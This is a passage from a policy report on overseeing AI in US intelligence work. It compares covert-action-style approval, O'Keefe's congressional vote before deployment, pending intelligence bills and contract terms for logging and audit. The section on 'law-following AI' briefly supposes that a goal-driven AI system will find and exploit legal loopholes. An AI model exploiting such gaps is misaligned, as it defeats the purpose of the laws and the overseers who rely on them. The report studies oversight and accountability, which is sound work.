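Suppose the neighbour lives in Ohio and officials use the list only to decide whom to watch more closely. The table applies the combined approach to the four arrangements.

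| Who runs the model | Power to act on the list | What the common limits add | Where they can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Armed force | Very limited inside the United States | Testing and a record check whenever an exception lets the Army act | The Army may stretch an exception, such as a threat to a base |
| (b) CIA | Limited foreign intelligence work, no policing | A bar on sending the FBI a name it could not lawfully have ranked | Secrecy may hide the transfer |
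| (c) Contractor for the CIA | None beyond the CIA's | The contractor itself must keep logs and test the model | The developer and the data seller may have kept no records |
| (d) Firm that sells the ranking | None, though it may analyse data it lawfully holds | The agency may buy only if the firm supplies its records and error rate | The firm may have discarded them, or may refuse |

The common limits help most in arrangement (c), because they would bind the contractor's staff directly instead of only through the CIA's duties.

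Arrangement (d) remains the hardest. The firm may have ranked the neighbour for an insurer months before any agency showed an interest. The definition did not apply then, because the firm was not ranking him to help officials decide whom to watch. A law that restricted the ranking itself might also conflict with the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, and struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for drug marketing. A safer law would put the duty on the agency and treat the purchase of a ranking as a use of AI. The agency would then have to refuse to buy from a seller that could not show how it had produced the list.

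Every organisation involved could also obey all the common limits and still put the neighbour under surveillance, because an official who checked only his phone records would confirm the mistake. The rule would have to require the official to look for an innocent explanation, starting with where the two men live.

If the neighbour lived abroad, he might have no protection. O'Keefe lists *domestic* intelligence among the possible subjects, and American surveillance law generally protects foreigners overseas much less than Americans. A limit can apply to the same function under all four arrangements and still exclude him because of his nationality and location. That is hard to reconcile with the first premise, since being watched by mistake affects his privacy in Hamburg much as it would in Ohio. Supporters who want limits only at home need a further reason, for example that a government owes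 more to its own people or that limits abroad would make foreign intelligence unworkable.

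## Proposed forms of oversight

Common limits on ranking people would not settle who approves a model before an agency uses it, or who finds out when it goes wrong. Most published proposals address those two questions more than what the limits should be. Deeks gave a practical reason for this in a spring 2026 lecture: people who disagree about what AI should do can often still agree on a procedure (summarised in Handrinos, 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*).

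### Rules modelled on covert action

In her article for Just Security, Deeks proposes a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law. The president would have to approve the riskiest uses, much as he signs findings for covert action. If Congress cannot agree on that, she wants it at least to require the executive to report on how it uses such AI. Precedents include notices of offensive cyber operations, yearly reports on foreign intelligence surveillance, and the reports that presidents send when they commit troops to hostilities.

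The statute would bind the president and the agencies, and would reach contractors through the agencies they work for. In the neighbour's case under arrangement (b), today's law requires a finding for the killing but not for the ranking. The statute would also require the president to approve the use of a model to choose targets, and the intelligence committees would hear about it. Because the approval would cover a kind of use rather than each output, it would partly answer Patel's worry that a model running all day produces no separate events to report. But one approval could then cover thousands of rankings, and perhaps several later versions of the model.

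A law modelled on the covert action law would share its weaknesses. The committees would have no vote, and the president could delay telling them. A president who wanted a list of his opponents would presumably sign the approval. His signature would still make him accountable, because he could not later blame the software or a junior official.

Deeks also wants the executive to set up an interagency review of high-risk AI tools, whether or not Congress acts. It would be modelled on the reviews that Presidents Obama and Biden set up for targeted killings and, reportedly, for offensive cyber operations. A State Department lawyer could then object to a CIA plan without risking his own agency's project. Lawyers would also advise early on whether to use machine learning at all and which data to leave out. But a president can abolish such a review without anyone's approval. In 2017 President Trump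 reportedly replaced Obama's rules on strikes with looser ones, and NSPM-11 likewise ended Biden's framework for AI.

### Allies, states and firms

Deeks also looks to foreign allies, states and cities, and technology companies as checks beyond the usual overseers. Each has something the executive needs, such as information, infrastructure or expertise, and each can sometimes see part of a secret programme. For example, an ally that supplies phone records could withhold them from an agency that planned to feed them to an untested model. Public opinion may also matter, because it affects which commercial tools firms build and so which ones agencies can buy.

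According to Handrinos, Deeks accepts that none of these checks is perfect or comprehensive. Allies have little reason to protect people in the United States and may want the same information for themselves. American suppliers have had less leverage since NSPM-11. Deeks is also sceptical of international agreements, because states could hardly enforce a ban on secret uses of AI. She expects small domestic steps unless a major crisis forces larger ones.

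### A vote before deployment

O'Keefe would give Congress the vote that the covert action model lacks. He reasons from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Senators vote on the head of a department but not on its clerks, which made sense when no single clerk could do much harm. If one AI system could do nearly all the work of a department, he argues, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of secretary.

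O'Keefe proposes that Congress first list "Protected Use Cases", functions in which abuse would threaten the constitutional order and later remedies would come too late. Congress would then ban AI from those functions by default, so that each deployment needed its own statute. Narrow AI systems would be exempt because they seem unlikely to displace civil servants on a destabilising scale. Testing and development would also be exempt, since agencies would need prototypes to show Congress. O'Keefe would fund these prototypes generously so that suppliers take part despite the risk of rejection.

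Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who wilfully helped them. These penalties would parallel those in the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. A supplier's liability would depend largely on whether it knew about the forbidden use. A developer that licenses a general model and cannot see the agency's prompts would seldom know, but the integrator that built the ranking tool almost certainly would.

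A new Congressional AI Research Office would help members judge the proposals. It would have a permanent staff of experts, like the Office of Technology Assessment that Congress once funded. Most of them, however, would work for either the majority or the minority, as committee staff do. They would run some tests themselves and check tests run by agencies and outside evaluators. Members could also try a prototype in a secure setting. O'Keefe does not want Congress to rely on executive bodies for this work, because the executive is the branch asking for approval.

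### One deployment from prototype to statute

The following example uses O'Keefe's steps with invented details. The intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security wants a frontier model to rank people in the United States for closer surveillance, based on border records and purchased phone location data.

1. The department's lawyers classify the use. Domestic intelligence analysis is on O'Keefe's provisional list and a frontier model is not narrow AI, so the ban applies. A program that only matched passport photos might have escaped it.
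2. A contractor builds a prototype under the testing exemption and runs it on closed cases. The department briefs the committees, and a member asks how the model treats people who live close together.
3. Staff of the research office add 1,000 innocent people who live next door to suspects. The model flags 140 of them. The contractor adds a comparison of home addresses, and the number falls to six.
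4. The president sends Congress a report with a technical description, the test results, the planned safeguards, and the people and purposes for which the system is meant.
5. Congress negotiates changes. The bill now allows 500 names a month, forbids ranking people for their political activity, requires quarterly reports and expires after two years. If the department misses a report, its authority ends.
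6. Both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it. The default ban still covers every other system.

The law would also list the changes the department could make on its own. Security fixes and a better interface are easy to allow. A new generation of the model is harder to allow, because the tests on neighbours would no longer apply to the system in use. If the law forbids the replacement, the department has to keep an ageing model while it goes back to Congress for permission. O'Keefe would let Congress decide this separately for each deployment and allow more changes as it gained confidence.

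The testing exemption is the easiest part to abuse. A test on current records may identify somebody who looks dangerous, and officials will want to act on it. O'Keefe considers defining testing tightly enough a manageable drafting task for Congress. A rule against acting on names from tests would be simple to write, but few officials would obey it if they thought the person named was a bomber.

### Gridlock, emergencies and leaks

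The objection O'Keefe takes most seriously is that a gridlocked Congress, which struggles to pass a budget, might delay useful systems for years. He replies that early Congresses set troop numbers and even daily rations, and that modern ones still take part in major defence purchases. He expects the automation of the executive to end in disaster without stronger congressional oversight, but admits that a new research office is unlikely to prompt Congress to act.

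Congress has shown in the past that it can control details, but not that it can keep pace with products that change every few months. A better argument for the scheme is that a default ban would require an agency to persuade Congress before going ahead, whereas at present it may often go ahead if Congress does nothing. But deadlock in Congress also makes the ban unlikely to pass, particularly as the president would have to sign it or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto.

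O'Keefe proposes no procedure for emergencies. If hackers shut down a city's hospitals, the FBI cannot wait for both chambers to vote on whether it may use a model that might trace them. Congress could borrow from the covert action law and let the president approve a use at once, as long as he recorded the decision within 48 hours and the permission soon lapsed unless Congress extended it. The short limit would be essential, since presidents have kept the national emergency over Iran in force for more than four decades.

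Secrecy creates a different difficulty, because a public statute that describes a surveillance system also reveals it to the people under surveillance. O'Keefe would give the research office cleared staff and secure computers, which would protect the files but not settle how 535 members can vote on something that most of them may not discuss. One possible model is S.4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for 2027, which authorises secret spending through a classified schedule sent to the president and the appropriations committees. Congress could approve a secret deployment in the same way, although most members would have to take the details on trust.

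### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe has also argued that developers should build government AI to be "law-following", so that it refuses illegal orders as a soldier or civil servant should. This is meant to restore some of the resistance that disappears when a model replaces officials. If an officer asked a law-following model for a list of political opponents to harass, it would refuse, and the officer would have to find human helpers, one of whom might reveal the plan.

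O'Keefe's 2026 article explains why legal limits alone are not enough. Laws always have gaps, and a clever AI system pursuing a goal will be good at finding them. Using a gap is legal by definition, so the system would have no reason to refuse. AI companies face a similar problem when they write rules for their models, so they combine firm prohibitions, such as those on serious help with mass-casualty weapons, with descriptions of the good character that should guide the model in unclear cases. Congress could not sensibly define good character in a statute, but it could examine how a particular system had behaved, much as senators examine a nominee's record. This is part of O'Keefe's case for a vote on each deployment.

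An AI model that follows the law would still rank a person from purchased phone records if an agency asked, because no settled rule forbids it. The model can also be deceived. If it cannot check whether a judge signed a warrant, it has to rely on the officer's word.

Someone also has to decide which interpretation of the law the model is trained on. In the NSA's bulk phone records programme, a model trained on the government's reading of the statute would have run the searches, while one trained on the appeals court's later reading would have refused. In doubtful cases, it may be safer for the model to stop and refer the question to a lawyer outside the operation. The agency should ask for this behaviour in the contract, because the D.C. Circuit has treated a supplier's own decision to train refusals into a model as manipulation.

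### The Senate's intelligence bill

Title VII of S.4615 requires much less of the agencies than O'Keefe's plan does. It would let them deploy AI without a vote and would mainly keep the intelligence committees better informed. Several of its eleven sections concern other matters, such as exports and security flaws.

Section 705 comes closest to requiring advance notice. The Director of National Intelligence would report to the intelligence committees 90 days after the bill became law, and every 180 days after that, on each "novel use" of AI that an agency was considering for the coming year. The term covers a capability not listed in the agency's AI inventory, any use that executive policy classes as high-impact, and any use that violates a restriction in the inventory. The report would describe the risks, the tests already done, and whether the agency could pay for the remaining tests.

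These reports would be classified, and the duty to report would end in October 2032. An agency that thought of a new use a week after one report could run the system for nearly six months before the next. The provision on contravening a restriction is also odd, because it would require an agency to announce that it might break its own rule without forbidding the breach.

Section 706 would require labels on AI outputs that go into intelligence useful for lethal targeting. An officer who found a name on a target list would see which model had helped put it there, what task the model had performed and whom to ask about it. The label would have to remain visible to anyone who later handled the data on an intelligence community system. The bill does not extend this requirement to a military command's computers, so the label could disappear just before someone decides whether to strike. A list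 used only for surveillance would not need a label.

Under section 702, the director would have 60 days to review the policies on AI in lethal targeting and 90 days to review every intelligence workflow that uses AI for that purpose. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who work for him, would study how and at what point frontier models cause errors. His report to the committees, due within 180 days, would list the tools and how much autonomy each has. It would also cover whether a person must check the output before it leaves the agency, and whether users know a tool's limits, such as the date its training data ends. The main report would be unclassified, which could give the public an official account it now lacks. But the director would be reviewing agencies he leads, and he would change policies only where he considered it appropriate.

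Section 703 deals mostly with AI agents. The director would have to consider rules for logging what an agent does, reversing unauthorised actions, and warning the agency that owns the data when an agent's abilities or uses change. He would also review whether officials can trace each action to a cleared person. Until that review was complete, other departments could not use intelligence information in their agents.

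These controls would probably not apply to the ranking model, because section 703's definition excludes any system that "solely generates informational or advisory output for a human operator". The rules would cover an agent that deleted a file but not a model that recommended a man for a target list. The section's incident tracking is similarly limited. It covers compromises to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems, which describes a hack better than a false match by a model working as designed.

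Section 711 of the bill, which restricts models linked to sexual abuse images, expressly covers systems that a contractor operates, but the reporting and labelling sections do not mention contractors. An agency should probably read those sections as covering work that a contractor does for it, but if it bought a ranking, it could report only what the seller disclosed.

Outside Title VII, section 306 might help an insider who saw something wrong. Employees of agencies and their contractors can take an urgent complaint directly to the intelligence committees, but they must first get instructions for doing so securely, so a director can stall them by not answering. Under the version of the section the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May, they could go to the committees without instructions if none came within seven days.

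### The House bill and the law as it stands

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill in July 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill would spend much more on frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, and would establish a chief AI officer to coordinate AI strategy across the intelligence community. Overseers would have one official to question, but that official would also have reason to favour the models, because the strategy would depend on these expensive new systems succeeding.

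The House bill would also give the intelligence community's inspector general more law enforcement powers to investigate fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement. These powers probably would not solve his main problem, slow and indirect access to the agencies' own records. Another provision would forbid agencies to conceal financial information from the intelligence committees. It may do more to expose a purchased ranking, because the government's only record of the purchase may be an invoice.

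Neither bill appears to have become law. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* still describes the House bill as approved by its committee and mentions no later step. Intelligence authorisation acts have recently passed as part of the annual defence act, which was also unfinished. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the defence act together with defence spending. Congress has not enacted Deeks's framework or O'Keefe's ban either. The intelligence authorisation act for 2023 already requires AI policies and the inventories that section 705 would use.

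### What agencies put in their AI contracts now

A contract can create records and rights of access without a new statute. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines how well agencies use that opportunity. It covers 13 AI purchases, with 44 contracts and agreements, at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. The auditors chose the cases for variety, so the results do not show how common each problem is. One of the 13, Maven, belongs to an intelligence agency, the NGA, which uses it to find possible targets in images for people to assess.

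Maven began without well-defined requirements because the Pentagon wanted it quickly. As a result, officials could not hold vendors to their weekly deliveries, and they added performance measures to later contracts. They also held a two-day meeting about data rights, but still wanted more training on the data rights clauses afterwards.

Two now-retired tools at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) show how missing contract clauses can cause problems. One team used an existing contract to save time and later found that it could not make the vendor test the product after the award. The other team had not obtained the rights it needed to share a model's damage assessments with state partners. It also noticed that the model confused different types of dwelling but did not record this, and FEMA kept the vendor for another year.

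Officials at the four agencies told GAO that they had each worked out how to buy AI on their own. None of the agencies required staff to record what they had learned. GAO recommended that all four require this, and all agreed. The budget office already tells civilian agencies to include contract terms on data, privacy and testing, but that guidance does not cover national security systems. In intelligence work, the terms therefore depend on each contract, at least until the governance policy promised in NSPM-11 is issued.

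### Terms that would support oversight

Five contract terms would have helped an inspector trace the neighbour's ranking. The most basic is a log, owned by the agency, that records the data, instructions, model version and results of each run, and what the official then did with the list. When the agency runs the model, the log should stay on the agency's computers, because the developer may be unable to see the prompts. In arrangement (d), the government does not run the model itself, so the seller would have to keep the log and hand it over with the list.

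Another contract term would give inspectors general direct access to the supplier's records and to the model, including the right to rerun it with a fact changed. The supplier would have to keep old versions for some years. Firms will object that this exposes trade secrets and costs money. A confidentiality duty can address most of the concern about trade secrets. The objection about cost is fair, but a firm can't show that the ranking was sound if it has discarded the model.

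An incident clause that defines incidents only as hacks and failures would not cover the neighbour's case, because the system worked. A better clause would include any case in which officials acted on a name and later found an innocent explanation. The supplier seldom learns of such cases, so the agency would have to report them to both the supplier and the inspector general.

A notice of model changes would be most useful if it described how they affect the results. Before putting a new version into use, the agency could rerun last month's search with it and count how many of the top 200 names had changed. NSPM-11 already requires the government to approve material modifications, so this would add a test to an existing step.

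The last term would extend all these duties to subcontractors. Without it, the integrator might keep perfect logs and still not know the margin of error in the phone positions, because the data seller never agreed to supply it. A broker with thousands of commercial customers may refuse the clause, and a small integrator cannot dictate terms to a frontier developer. The government has more bargaining power. According to GAO, the Army rejected a proposal to charge about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year for AI licences and is looking for cheaper terms. Putting a standard clause in every intelligence contract would also help, because suppliers could not then win business by offering less access than their rivals.

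Unlike a statute, contract terms can normally be enforced only by the parties, and an agency that is pleased with the list a firm supplies may not want to know how the firm produced it. The right of access should therefore belong to the inspector general, who could use it without the agency's permission.

Access is harder for Congress. In 2026 President Trump directed federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with it on those requests, according to a news summary in Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The duty to notify does not forbid firms from answering, but the administration would learn what a committee was investigating before the committee heard from the firm, and a company that depends on federal contracts has reason to be careful about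 what it hands over.

### How far each proposal reaches

The table assumes that the government adopts each proposal as described. It compares the proposals with the four arrangements of the running example and the four accountability gaps: coverage, information, responsibility and remedy. Remedy does not appear in the last column because no proposal gives an injured person a new right to compensation. O'Keefe's penalties would punish an official but not compensate the neighbour. Good logs could give him evidence for a claim under existing law, if he learned of the list and the government did not keep the logs secret.

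| Proposal | (a) Armed force | (b) Intelligence agency | (c) Contractor for the agency | (d) Firm selling a ranking | Gaps it would narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeks's framework statute | High-risk uses | High-risk uses | Through the agency | Only if buying counts as use | Coverage, information, responsibility |
| Interagency review | High-risk tools | High-risk tools | Through the agency | Only if the agency submits the purchase | Responsibility, and information within the executive |
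| O'Keefe's approval scheme | Mainly domestic uses | Mainly domestic uses | Yes, with penalties for wilful help | Only if buying counts as use | Coverage, information, responsibility |
| Law-following AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the agency demands it | None directly, though it may prevent clear breaches |
| S.4615, Title VII | Only its intelligence agencies | Yes | Probably, through the agency | Only what the seller discloses | Information |
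| House intelligence bill | Only its intelligence agencies | Yes | Through the inspector general | Perhaps through spending records | Information, some responsibility |
| Contract terms | If it uses an outside supplier | If it uses an outside supplier | Yes, including subcontractors | If the purchase contract includes them | Information, some responsibility |
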